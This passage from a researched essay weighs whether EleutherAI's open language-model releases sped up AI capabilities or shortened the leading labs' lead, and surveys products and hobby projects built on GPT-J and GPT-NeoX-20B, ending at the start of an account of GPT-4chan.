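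By the same formula, GLM-130B used almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3 (6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.1 × 10²³). Zeng and colleagues also compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter with very little loss of accuracy. The compressed model ran on four gaming cards, only twice as many as Black and colleagues had recommended for GPT-NeoX-20B. By the autumn of 2022, a well-equipped hobbyist could run a model of about GPT-3's quality at home, one that a Chinese university and company had built for their own reasons.

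### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI had set out to build a model of GPT-3's size, and its limited hardware largely explains why it did not. GPT-3 took about 5.6 times as much compute to train as GPT-NeoX-20B. At the rate EleutherAI achieved on its 96 GPUs, a training run with that much compute would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous training, even if so large a model had trained as efficiently on those machines. Meta trained the largest version of OPT in about two months on 992 GPUs, each with twice the memory of EleutherAI's. Tsinghua had 768 GPUs for 60 days.

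Charles Foster, who contributed to EleutherAI's testing software, listed a wish not to speed up AI timelines among the reasons for stopping at 20 billion parameters. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach human level or beyond, and people who worry about the dangers often want more time to prepare. If EleutherAI held back partly for this reason, some of its members took the critics' concern seriously enough to act on it.

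In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues acknowledged that the release might accelerate capabilities research, but expected the effect to be small because the most aggressive developers already had stronger models. They added that this reasoning depended on the circumstances of that release. It would not have been enough to justify releasing a public model as good as GPT-3. They urged anyone considering the release of a more powerful model to think carefully about what to publish and when.

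It is hard to tell how much this restraint mattered. A group without the hardware to train a larger model gives up little by deciding not to, and by the summer of 2022 OPT and BLOOM had removed much of the need for another one. EleutherAI's members also do not seem to have agreed about holding back. Biderman, one of GPT-NeoX-20B's lead authors, was among the main contributors to BLOOM, which anyone could download and which had nearly nine times as many parameters.

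## Whether the releases shortened the closed labs' lead

EleutherAI's best model was well behind GPT-3, so the group could not threaten OpenAI's position directly. Critics argue, however, that open releases help other developers catch up with the leading laboratories, and that a laboratory with close competitors will spend less time on safety.

### The critics' argument

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

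1. EleutherAI's releases gave other developers something they lacked, such as weights, code, data or confidence that a project like this was feasible.
2. With that help, those developers caught up with the leading laboratories sooner.
3. Their progress cut the leaders' lead, or made the leaders hurry to protect it.
4. A laboratory with a shorter lead has less time to make its systems safe before it must release them or fall behind.

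The conclusion follows only if every step holds. Some AI safety funders acted on the concern. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund recalled telling Leahy that the fund would not support EleutherAI, because its work looked mostly like capabilities research, but that it might pay for safety research by some of the same people.

Hobbhahn and Räuker discussed EleutherAI in a 2022 forum post about what they called accidental acceleration, where people trying to make AI safer may speed up its development, for example by finding a better training technique that then leaks to less careful developers. An EleutherAI member made the same argument as the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, that the group's models were too far behind the frontier to add much to capabilities. The member also said that safety researchers might well need access to large models for their results to apply to more powerful systems. The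 response was that any access that helps safety-minded researchers also helps other researchers.

Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from keyword searches that about one in 100 AI papers in 2021 concerned safety. If safety researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to use an open model, about 99 in every 100 users would be working on something other than safety. But most of those users were not trying to match OpenAI, and their number does not show that any developer caught up sooner.

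### The "99% of the damage" argument

In 2021, EleutherAI published its reasons for wanting to release a model like GPT-3. One reason, which Leahy also gave to Shevlane, was that OpenAI had done almost all the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI put the share at more than 99%. It argued that if performance kept improving with scale, any organisation with enough money could now build such a model, and nobody could do much to prevent it.

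EleutherAI backed this up with an estimate, which it attributed to OpenAI, that OpenAI's lead was about six months at best. It also listed six large models from well-funded developers: Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. It argued that if volunteers could put together such a model in their free time, "just about anyone can".

The list is weaker than it looks. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG came out before GPT-3 and were at most a tenth of its size. Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0 were sparse, so their parameter counts overstate how much compute was used to train them. Cottier was 90% confident that the full version of PanGu-α was clearly weaker than GPT-3, since its developers had used only about a sixth as much compute. He gave HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean internet company Naver, only a 50% chance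 of having matched GPT-3.

EleutherAI's prediction about rich developers was more accurate than its list. Cottier identified nine models on GPT-3's scale that other developers built before Meta published OPT in May 2022. Seven were publicly known by the end of 2021, before GPT-NeoX-20B was released.

The claim that just about anyone could build a GPT-3-like model was less accurate. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company or independent group had built one on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. The known developers were all AI companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one. EleutherAI did not succeed either, but Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the hardware. Cottier suspected that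 this was too confident, but thought it more than 20% likely that EleutherAI would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute from the start.

The six-month figure resembles an estimate from an October 2020 workshop that OpenAI held with Stanford researchers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that participants suggested developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the estimate may not have come from OpenAI.

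The forecast was accurate for one competitor. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Meta published its explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 after 23 months, and Cottier later decided that even this attempt probably should not count as a successful replication.

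Those intervals also start from the GPT-3 paper's publication, although a lead starts when the leader first has the capability. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing the paper. That would put DeepMind about 14 months behind OpenAI.

In its post, EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and considered it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Open weights add little to the danger if those actors can afford to train their own models, but if they can't, the weights may be what they lack. Cottier estimated that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run a GPT-3-like model independently, while only about ten organisations had built one.

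### When the attention came

Leahy repeated the 99% figure in a 2022 interview. He said that people who thought EleutherAI had drawn attention to large language models were showing hindsight bias. According to him, everyone at the AI laboratories OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain already knew about these models and worked out the details very quickly, and only the people worried about AI risk had missed them.

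That fits DeepMind better than Google. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Cottier concluded that Google had focused less on scale than DeepMind had, and that DeepMind had focused less on it than OpenAI.

Most of the public attention also came later than "the moment the paper was published", in EleutherAI's phrase. OpenAI released the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and for more than six weeks afterwards, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. Searches rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked in the week of 19 July, when people with early access to the API were posting demonstrations on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing working software.

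This undermines the idea that little matters once a paper is out, though it hardly shifts the blame to EleutherAI, since OpenAI was responsible for both the paper and the API. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. EleutherAI also attracted publicity, and its message was that a small group could build such a model too. But by the time it published GPT-Neo, the public had known about GPT-3 for ten months, and several companies had probably started on their own models.

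### How much time each kind of help saved

Cottier estimated the size of these effects. Cottier thought each range below had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| What became available | Who it helped | Time saved | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Open code for training GPT-3, had OpenAI published it | EleutherAI, with GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
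| The same code | Meta, with OPT | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM, published long after GPT-3 | Leading developers | 1 month at most | Cottier was 90% confident of this limit |
| Wide access to OPT and BLOOM | Anyone improving performance on particular tasks | half a month | 0 to 2 months |

The pattern supports EleutherAI's position. The leading laboratories gained far more from knowing about GPT-3 than from anyone's training code a year or two later, because they already had private code that did the same job. Free code helped most where experienced engineers were scarce. It would have saved EleutherAI's part-time volunteers about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta.

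These estimates do not support EleutherAI's figure of 99%, though. If knowledge of GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind six months and training code that arrived late saved them up to one month, the code could account for as much as a seventh of the total. At the low end of the range for GPT-3, the two effects could be the same size. EleutherAI did not explain how it arrived at its figure, and the estimates are too rough to confirm anything so precise.

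Cottier's half-month estimate is for OPT and BLOOM, and it is hard to say how it would apply to EleutherAI's models. Cottier kept the figure low partly because other open models soon followed, and partly because researchers could already study GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The API was also available when GPT-J-6B came out, but the next comparable open model was six months away. GPT-J-6B may therefore have brought some fine-tuned applications forward by more than half a month, though it was a much weaker model. Cottier expected OPT and BLOOM to have no significant effect on more basic abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt, because those improve mainly through training with more compute and data.

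These are all one researcher's judgements. Cottier reached the six-month figure by starting from trends in training compute, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early (5 to 17), and adjusting for what three researchers had said. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, said that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had probably moved other developers in this direction about a year early. Turc thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Cottier could not tell whether the speed-up came from the paper, the excitement that followed or inside knowledge.

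Cottier's series also gives two estimates of how much time the GPT-NeoX-20B project saved by using GPT-3's published training settings: two weeks in one part and a month in another. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it shows that the central estimates are only rough.

### What other developers lacked

Developers trying to match GPT-3 lacked compute and engineering expertise most, and model weights provide neither. Building a model nine times larger than GPT-NeoX-20B normally requires training it from scratch, and the smaller model mostly confirms a design that OpenAI had already described in its paper.

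Cottier scored the kinds of published material that help others reproduce a closed model, with 5 as the most important. Software for large-scale training scored 5, method details built up over many papers scored 4, and smaller open models and open datasets scored 3 each. EleutherAI contributed to all four, but the software Cottier chiefly had in mind was Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which the two companies had given away. EleutherAI built its own training code on top of both. Black found them frustrating to work with but was glad to have them.

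The dates rule out some effects that critics might suspect. DeepMind finished Gopher three months before EleutherAI published any weights. Naver bought its supercomputer in October 2020 and may have started training HyperCLOVA that month. Meta finished training its largest OPT model around January 2022, so the GPT-NeoX-20B weights, published that February, came too late to help. EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, could have helped, since Meta used part of it. Cottier thought it might have saved Meta more than a week, but noted that using somebody else's data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves.

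Meanwhile, better chips and training methods were making it much cheaper to match GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the final training run for GPT-3 cost OpenAI $12 million ($5 million to $33 million), and that Meta's equivalent cost $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Most of the difference came from better Nvidia chips. In March 2022, DeepMind published a study showing that training a smaller model on more text makes better use of the same compute. Rethink Priorities estimated that this cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. DeepMind, a closed lab, thus saved those trying to catch up more with one paper than EleutherAI could have with its weights.

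In a statement to the US Senate, EleutherAI's Biderman described open-source researchers as the "core innovation engine" of AI and credited them with key advances in training efficiency and model design. This seems to conflict with the claim by EleutherAI members that its releases contributed very little to capabilities. Both can be true if the advances came from methods that many groups published over many years, rather than from the weights of three models. But in that case critics should worry more about EleutherAI's papers and code than about downloads of its models.

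Leahy seems to have seen the danger similarly. He said in the 2022 interview that EleutherAI had discovered at least two capability advances before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. EleutherAI later published on it. Such an idea is useful to every laboratory with a large model, including the leading ones, and needs no extra hardware.

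### Whether open models made OpenAI hurry

By late 2022, OpenAI's leaders were planning around open competitors. In an email to the board on 1 October that year, chief executive Sam Altman said he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, the company associated with the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

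Altman's reason was that he expected such a release to discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. In an internal message reproduced in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), somebody at the company objected to pushing something out within a couple of weeks, whatever it took, because OpenAI had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model.

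These messages are good evidence that the threat of an open release could affect OpenAI's timing, but much weaker evidence that EleutherAI's releases did. Altman wrote eight months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, when Meta and BigScience had already published larger models, and the competitor he named was Stability. He was also proposing to give away a model close in capability to one that was already two years old, which would not have required OpenAI to train its next frontier model any faster. OpenAI released no such language model that year or the next.

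His reasoning can also support EleutherAI. If a free model makes it harder for newcomers to get funding, GPT-J-6B may have discouraged a few start-ups from training models of the same size. The release would then have delayed some competitors while helping others. This is speculation, but no more so than the idea that the release made OpenAI hurry.

Open models might also put pressure on a closed laboratory by being cheaper to use. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words would cost about $240 in computing for someone running BLOOM, against $4,000 through OpenAI's API. The $240 excludes the labour of setting up the model, which would take a very good computer science graduate about three months, so a customer would need to generate a great deal of text before the saving covered the salary. EleutherAI's smaller models were cheaper to run and easier to set up, but they could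 not replace GPT-3 for a customer who needed its quality.

OpenAI also had commercial competition by then. The Israeli company AI21 Labs began offering its own GPT-3-sized model through an API in August 2021, with free access for light users. If OpenAI cut prices or shortened its waiting list after that date, it could have been responding to AI21 or benefiting from cheaper hardware, so the timing alone would not show that open weights were responsible.

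According to EleutherAI, its sponsor CoreWeave hoped to weaken Microsoft's position. But CoreWeave rented out computing power, so it stood to gain from more people running large models whether or not anyone caught up with OpenAI.

### Whether the leaders used their lead for safety

The last step of the critics' argument depends on how a lab uses its lead. A lab that is 12 months ahead can spend up to 12 months testing a model and still release it first. If a competitor gets help that cuts the lead to 11 months, the lab has one month less. But this reduces safety work only if the lab would have spent that month on safety, rather than on building a bigger model or winning more customers.

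Some evidence suggests that the leading labs did use their lead time for caution. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both labs seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model until people better understood its possible harms. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had been "white-knuckling it" before publishing GPT-3, because it would have hurt the company if someone else had released a paper first.

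That is the mechanism critics describe, since a laboratory that fears being overtaken finds it harder to wait. But OpenAI was waiting in late 2019 and early 2020, before EleutherAI existed, and it feared competition from other laboratories. DeepMind then kept Gopher private until December 2021, months after EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B. If those releases put pressure on DeepMind to publish, they did not prevent a year's delay. DeepMind might have waited even longer without them, but it seems unlikely that it would rush out a model that had surpassed GPT-3 because of models that could not match GPT-3.

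The number of serious competitors matters, and so does the distance between them. Cottier's work for Rethink Priorities recommended aiming for fewer developers near the front and slower diffusion in general, partly by sharing less data and fewer algorithmic insights. It also recommended some support for research outside the leading companies, mainly on making AI safe. Cottier was sympathetic to the critics' general position, so the finding that late open releases had little effect on Google, DeepMind or OpenAI is more convincing.

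### Whether "others would have done it" is an excuse

The argument that somebody else would build the technology anyway predates EleutherAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. In 2021, EleutherAI argued that rich developers would copy GPT-3 regardless of what volunteers did. In 2022, Altman wanted to release an open model before Stability could.

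Each developer may have judged the competition correctly, but all of them can make this argument at once. EleutherAI could say that its six-billion-parameter model made a difference of six months at most, because Meta published a similar one in December 2021. Meta could say that its model made no difference, because EleutherAI's was already out. Both statements can be true, but neither accounts for the extra time the public would have waited for a third developer if both had held back.

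A measure of acceleration should subtract what others would have done anyway. The argument that others would have acted anyway is a safer guide to conduct for a developer who cannot influence them. EleutherAI's volunteers had little hope of persuading DeepMind not to train Gopher. A leading laboratory has more influence, and participants at the 2020 workshop widely agreed that frontier developers should use their temporary lead to set norms for the rest.

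Such norms sometimes work. AI21 trained a model similar to GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's schedule for releasing it, despite doubting that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify the delay. Leahy decided not to release his version of GPT-2 after researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, persuaded him that it would set a bad precedent. Other people still published copies of GPT-2 within months.

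The claim that others would have done it is also incomplete without an estimate of when. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling, it would have taken six months (1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Cottier found it plausible that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, though the evidence was thin. A developer that believes a competitor is weeks away, when it is actually a year away, can start the race it wanted to avoid.

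The argument also doesn't clearly distinguish building a model from releasing it. EleutherAI listed developers who had built large models and was right that more would follow. But none of the nine GPT-3-like models that Cottier found from the two years before OPT had publicly downloadable weights. The spread of these models among wealthy companies is a good answer to the charge that EleutherAI cut OpenAI's lead, since those companies were the ones catching up, but it does little to answer the charge that EleutherAI gave ordinary users access to such models sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

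EleutherAI did not think the argument justified releasing every model. In the 2021 post, it said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. Leahy said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J-6B might have been a mistake, although he did not think so. He thought people who disagreed with him had a reasonable case.

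## Products, hobby projects and misuse built on the weights

Companies and hobbyists used EleutherAI's weights to write fiction, run companion chatbots and build ChatGPT-style assistants. A few people used them, or said they did, to produce hate speech and phishing emails. Hardly any of these users could have trained a comparable model, so their work is the best evidence for claim A, that the releases gave more people access sooner. The dates suggest that the earliest projects gained up to six months. Those that began after mid-2022 gained much less, because they could have built on other open models.

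### Why outsiders chose GPT-J

Most of these projects used GPT-J-6B. It was clearly better than GPT-Neo and needed less than a third of the memory of GPT-NeoX-20B.

GPT-J-6B was still awkward to run when it came out. An early review, *Fun and Dystopia With AI-Based Code Generation Using GPT-J-6B*, reported that the model needed one of Google's TPUs to generate text at a reasonable speed. People without one could try a free web demo or a notebook that ran on Google's computers.

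Users soon made the model smaller, which they could do only because they had the weights. The original file was 24 gigabytes, and storing each parameter in two bytes instead of four cuts that in half. hakurei's *lit-6B*, a fine-tuned version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes up 12.1 gigabytes. hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit* stores about one byte per parameter and takes up 6.2 gigabytes, small enough for a single gaming graphics card. In 2023 the company Nomic AI published a fine-tuned version at half a byte per parameter that ran on an ordinary processor. Home users therefore gained access in stages, with June 2021 the earliest date any of them could run the model.

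GPT-J's Apache 2.0 licence also let people sell what they made with it. Meta restricted its OPT models, released in May 2022, and its LLaMA models, released in February 2023, to non-commercial research. A company that wanted to own a model and charge for it therefore had fewer options than a hobbyist did.

Fine-tuning GPT-J cost much less than training it. By 2023, a company could turn the model into a simple assistant for $100 or $200.

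On GPT-J's download page, EleutherAI warned that the model was not a product in itself and was unsuitable for public-facing use without further work. When it announced GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI called the model a research artefact and recommended against using it in a commercial service "without careful consideration". The licence did not require users to follow this advice.

### Services that sold access to the models

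CoreWeave, EleutherAI's sponsor, was among the first to sell access to GPT-NeoX-20B. On the day the model was announced, CoreWeave launched GooseAI, a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI. GooseAI ran open-weight models on its own servers and charged for each request, much as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Customers could use GPT-NeoX-20B without a graphics card of their own, and before its weights were public.

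GooseAI copied the format of better-known APIs so that developers could switch by changing a line or two of code. CoreWeave promised savings of more than 70% in one announcement and of up to 70% compared with OpenAI in another. Neither figure means much for a customer who needed the quality of the full GPT-3.

The price list that GooseAI published shows what else its customers could choose:

| Model | Price per request |
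|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B or FairSeq 1.3B | $0.00011 |
| GPT-J-6B or FairSeq 6.7B | $0.00045 |
| FairSeq 13B | $0.00125 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | $0.00265 |

GooseAI charged the same for Meta's FairSeq models as for EleutherAI's at the two smaller sizes. It could have opened in February 2022 without any of EleutherAI's models, but its largest model would then have had 13 billion parameters. Customers would have lost GPT-NeoX-20B, which was better at arithmetic than FairSeq 13B and cost about twice as much.

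NovelAI also used both developers' models. Its subscribers write stories with a language model that NovelAI has fine-tuned on fiction. Its second model, Sigurd, was a version of GPT-J. According to Tutorialspoint, a later model called Euterpe used FairSeq 13B, and Krake used GPT-NeoX-20B. NovelAI released Krake on 11 March 2022, 30 days after GPT-NeoX-20B's weights became public. The company considered Krake a good all-rounder but warned that it was slow.

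NovelAI released the weights of two experimental models, Genji and Snek, after it stopped offering them to subscribers. Snek wrote Python code and was a fine-tune of Euterpe, which was built on Meta's weights. An open release by one developer can lead to further releases by its users, but this happened with Meta's models as well as EleutherAI's.

### Chai's companion chatbots

Chai Research, a British start-up whose app lets people chat with invented characters, built a much larger business on GPT-J. In *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a Latent Space podcast interview, founder William Beauchamp said he first wrote bots that discussed the news or suggested recipes, but nobody wanted them. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and about 20 people talked to it for an average of 20 minutes each.

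Chai later let users create their own characters by choosing a name and a picture and writing a prompt. Beauchamp recalled that GPT-J produced the replies. He had put about £2 million of his own money into the company, and estimated that running the six-billion-parameter model cost roughly a dollar per user per year, which suited that budget.

By early 2023, Chai was using lit-6B, a version of GPT-J that hakurei had fine-tuned on two gigabytes of light novels, erotica and other literature. The fine-tuning used free computing from the same Google programme that had supplied EleutherAI. The project's Hugging Face page dates from hakurei's first upload on 8 November 2021, a month before Meta published the FairSeq models. A hobbyist had adapted a model trained by volunteers, and a company then offered the result to the public, without any of them needing the others' permission.

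Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how Chai made the chatbot more engaging. They had found that fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland, while fine-tuning on novels and screenplays made them more captivating. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Its training data was 50 million partial conversations from the app, along with records of whether users wrote back, asked for a different reply or gave a good rating. For each message, GPT-J wrote several possible replies, and the app showed the one that the smaller model scored highest.

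Chai tested this by giving some users the ordinary chatbot and others the version that chose among replies. The best version lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. In a longer test with at least 10,000 new users in each group, it increased the share still using the app after 30 days by more than 30% relative to the ordinary chatbot.

How many people this reached is less clear. Irvine and colleagues wrote that the app had millions of daily users. In the later interview with Latent Space, Beauchamp said it had about 100,000 a day around the beginning of 2023 and roughly a million over a year. The lower daily figure is more plausible, since he had no obvious reason to understate his company's early success. Even 100,000 a day is far more people than would have run GPT-J on their own computers.

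GPT-J probably helped Chai start earlier. The company began building on the model in 2021, when OpenAI reviewed apps that used GPT-3 and might well have rejected one that let anyone create a character and say anything to it. Without GPT-J, Chai could have used a FairSeq model from December 2021, so GPT-J sped it up by at most about six months. Chai lost this advantage after the better-funded Character.AI launched a similar service with a stronger model, and Chai's users complained that its chatbots were much less intelligent.

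### Dolly and other assistants

GPT-J often continues the text of an instruction instead of following it. In March 2023, engineers at the data company Databricks asked it for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, and it wrote a list of comments about Poe, including advice against writing love letters to the dead. After half an hour of fine-tuning, the model wrote the letter.

Databricks called the fine-tuned model Dolly, after the cloned sheep. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Hello Dolly* that they used about 50,000 questions and answers from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had turned LLaMA into an assistant earlier that month. Training took 30 minutes on one machine. The company told SiliconANGLE (2023) that anybody could do the same for a hundred dollars.

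The published results consisted of examples. In one, GPT-J was asked for five science-fiction books and, before fine-tuning, produced text about not having read anything that year. After fine-tuning, it produced a numbered list of five, although one book appeared twice. Conover and colleagues stressed that the quality of the writing mattered less than the improvement in following instructions. They suggested that much of ChatGPT's appeal might come from this kind of training data rather than from a larger or better underlying model.

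Later discoveries complicate any estimate of a model's usefulness made on the day of its release. When EleutherAI published GPT-J in 2021, nobody had yet shown that training it on a small set of questions and answers could make it behave like a chatbot. Other people's discoveries made the weights more useful two years later, when it was too late to withdraw them.

Conover and colleagues wrote that Dolly would have been impossible without GPT-J. This overstates GPT-J's role, because by March 2023 they could have tried the same training on several other open models. GPT-J's permissive licence was a good reason to prefer it, but Dolly was not open for commercial use until its next version. Willison (2023) regretted that Databricks had reused Alpaca's data, which had licence restrictions of its own.

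Nomic AI chose GPT-J for its licence. The company had released GPT4All, an assistant based on LLaMA, in March 2023. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues recalled in *GPT4All* that more than 10,000 people joined its chat server and that there was "massive demand" for a version they could use commercially. LLaMA's terms did not allow commercial use, so Nomic repeated the work with GPT-J.

In *GPT4All-J*, the new model's technical report, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) describe collecting about a million examples and removing duplicates, badly formatted entries and very short prompts. They published about 800,000, covering word problems, code, conversations, poems and stories. Many of the answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which Nomic had paid about $800 across its two projects. Training the final model took eight hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs and cost $200. All the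 experiments together cost about $5,000.

Anand and colleagues compared the model with others on seven tests of common sense and simple knowledge. The averages of their scores are:

| Model | Built on | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | – | 58.4 |
| GPT4All-J | GPT-J | 58.2 |
| Dolly | GPT-J | 60.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | – | 61.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA 7B | 62.5 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-J a more convenient assistant but not a much more knowledgeable one. GPT4All-J, a fine-tuned version, gained eight points on yes-or-no questions but lost seven on easy science questions. LLaMA 7B, a model of about the same size, did better than both without fine-tuning.

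Nomic released GPT4All-J's weights under Apache 2.0, but the model was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. Anand and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's terms prohibited people from using those answers to develop competing commercial models.

GPT-J brought this product forward by only a few weeks. GPT4All-J came out in April 2023, and in May the American company MosaicML released MPT-7B, a stronger model that companies could also use commercially. Nomic AI made the same kind of assistant, *gpt4all-mpt*, by fine-tuning MPT-7B on the data it had prepared for GPT-J.

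Together, an American computing company, adapted two of EleutherAI's models. In November 2022 it released GPT-JT, a version of GPT-J that it had trained further on machines joined by slow network connections. In March 2023 it released OpenChatKit, a set of tools for building chatbots. The set included a version of GPT-NeoX-20B that Together and its partners had fine-tuned on about 43 million instructions. Dolly appeared two weeks later. In a span of about five weeks, three companies released assistants based on EleutherAI's models. ChatGPT had created demand for such assistants, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were among the models that companies could use to meet it.

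### Hobbyists and other languages

Fiction was the most popular hobby use that left a public record. KoboldAI, a community that develops free story-writing software, published many fine-tuned models. It fine-tuned one of them, *GPT-NeoX-20B-Skein*, on light novels and interactive fiction, in which the reader types what a character does next. KoboldAI used EleutherAI's software as well as its weights, training the model on Google TPUs with a heavily modified version of the code Ben Wang had written for GPT-J.

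Another KoboldAI model, *GPT-NeoX-20B-Erebus*, generated adult fiction. Its Hugging Face page carries a warning that it has a very strong bias towards sexual material. Writers of such stories had a particular reason to want the weights, because the owner of an API can forbid the subject and read what its customers write. GPT-NeoX-20B may not have been essential, since KoboldAI also published versions of Erebus based on Meta's OPT models, which came out three months after GPT-NeoX-20B.

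Some hobby models spread beyond the projects that produced them. Hugging Face's *koboldai-gpt-j-6b-adventure*, a KoboldAI version of GPT-J for text adventures, is now in Microsoft's online model catalogue. Pygmalion, a volunteer project, fine-tuned GPT-J for role-play and published the result in early 2023 as a free alternative to Character.AI. The artist Yuma Kishi used obake2ai's *MaryGPT*, also based on GPT-J, to help make art and plan exhibitions.

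GPT-J also let people build models in other languages with less computing, because they could start from a model that could already generate text instead of from random weights. The Swiss company Coteries trained it on French text to make Cedille, and the BERTIN project made a Spanish version. Both groups still needed a good deal of text and computing because EleutherAI had trained GPT-J mainly on English.

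These projects support claim A more clearly than the commercial assistants do, because several were under way before comparable models appeared. Lit-6B and Cedille both came out in November 2021. If their developers had waited for FairSeq, they would have started at least six months later than they could with GPT-J, though by working faster they might have shortened the delay in release.

### What download counts can show

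Nobody has a reliable count of the people who used EleutherAI's models. The obvious source is Hugging Face, which counts downloads and lists models built from other models. Two large studies from 2025 show how much these records can help.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. EleutherAI was not among the ten most-downloaded developers over that period. The tenth, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 2.3% of downloads, so EleutherAI had at most that share.

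EleutherAI's models could still have been important despite their low share of downloads. Until late 2022, around three-quarters of all downloads were of small models that classify text or help people search it. The average downloaded model had 217 million parameters, and GPT-J had about 28 times as many. The low share is therefore weak evidence of GPT-J's position among models that generate text. The ranking also credits a fine-tuned model to whoever uploaded it, so downloads of lit-6B count toward hakurei's total rather than EleutherAI's.

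Raw download counts exaggerate the popularity of older models. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated automated software keeps downloading models from before 2023 without really using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly downloads a tiny version of OPT for its own tests. The researchers therefore counted only downloads from each model's first year when they ranked developers. A large download count on GPT-J's page today could come partly from similar automated downloads.

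Hugging Face's download records also omit some uses. EleutherAI first published GPT-NeoX-20B on another site, The Eye, and the records exclude downloads from there. GooseAI's customers used the models without downloading them. The number of downloads also does not show how much a model was used. Chai could serve 100,000 people a day from a single copy of lit-6B, and a student might download GPT-J five times without ever getting it to work.

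Counts of derived models have a different problem, which is that they leave some models out. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using tags that link a fine-tuned model to the one it came from. The trees omit any link whose tag is missing, and they don't include companies' private versions.

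The creation dates are also unreliable for the months that matter most here, June to December 2021, when GPT-J had no close competitor in English. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording models' creation dates on 2 March 2022 and assigned that day's date to everything already on the site. A version of GPT-J from July 2021 would therefore appear to have come out on the same day as one from February 2022.

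Better records still would not show what people would have done without EleutherAI's models. A million downloads could mean that a million people got something they would otherwise have had to wait for, or that they chose EleutherAI's model over another they would have liked almost as much. Projects such as NovelAI and GPT4All are more informative because their developers switched between models and the dates are on record.

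### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher announced a version of GPT-J that he called "the worst AI ever". He had fine-tuned it on more than 134 million posts from a section of the message board 4chan known for racism and misogyny. He then used it to run several accounts on the same board. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, writes that the accounts published about 30,000 posts in a few days before Kilcher revealed what he had done.

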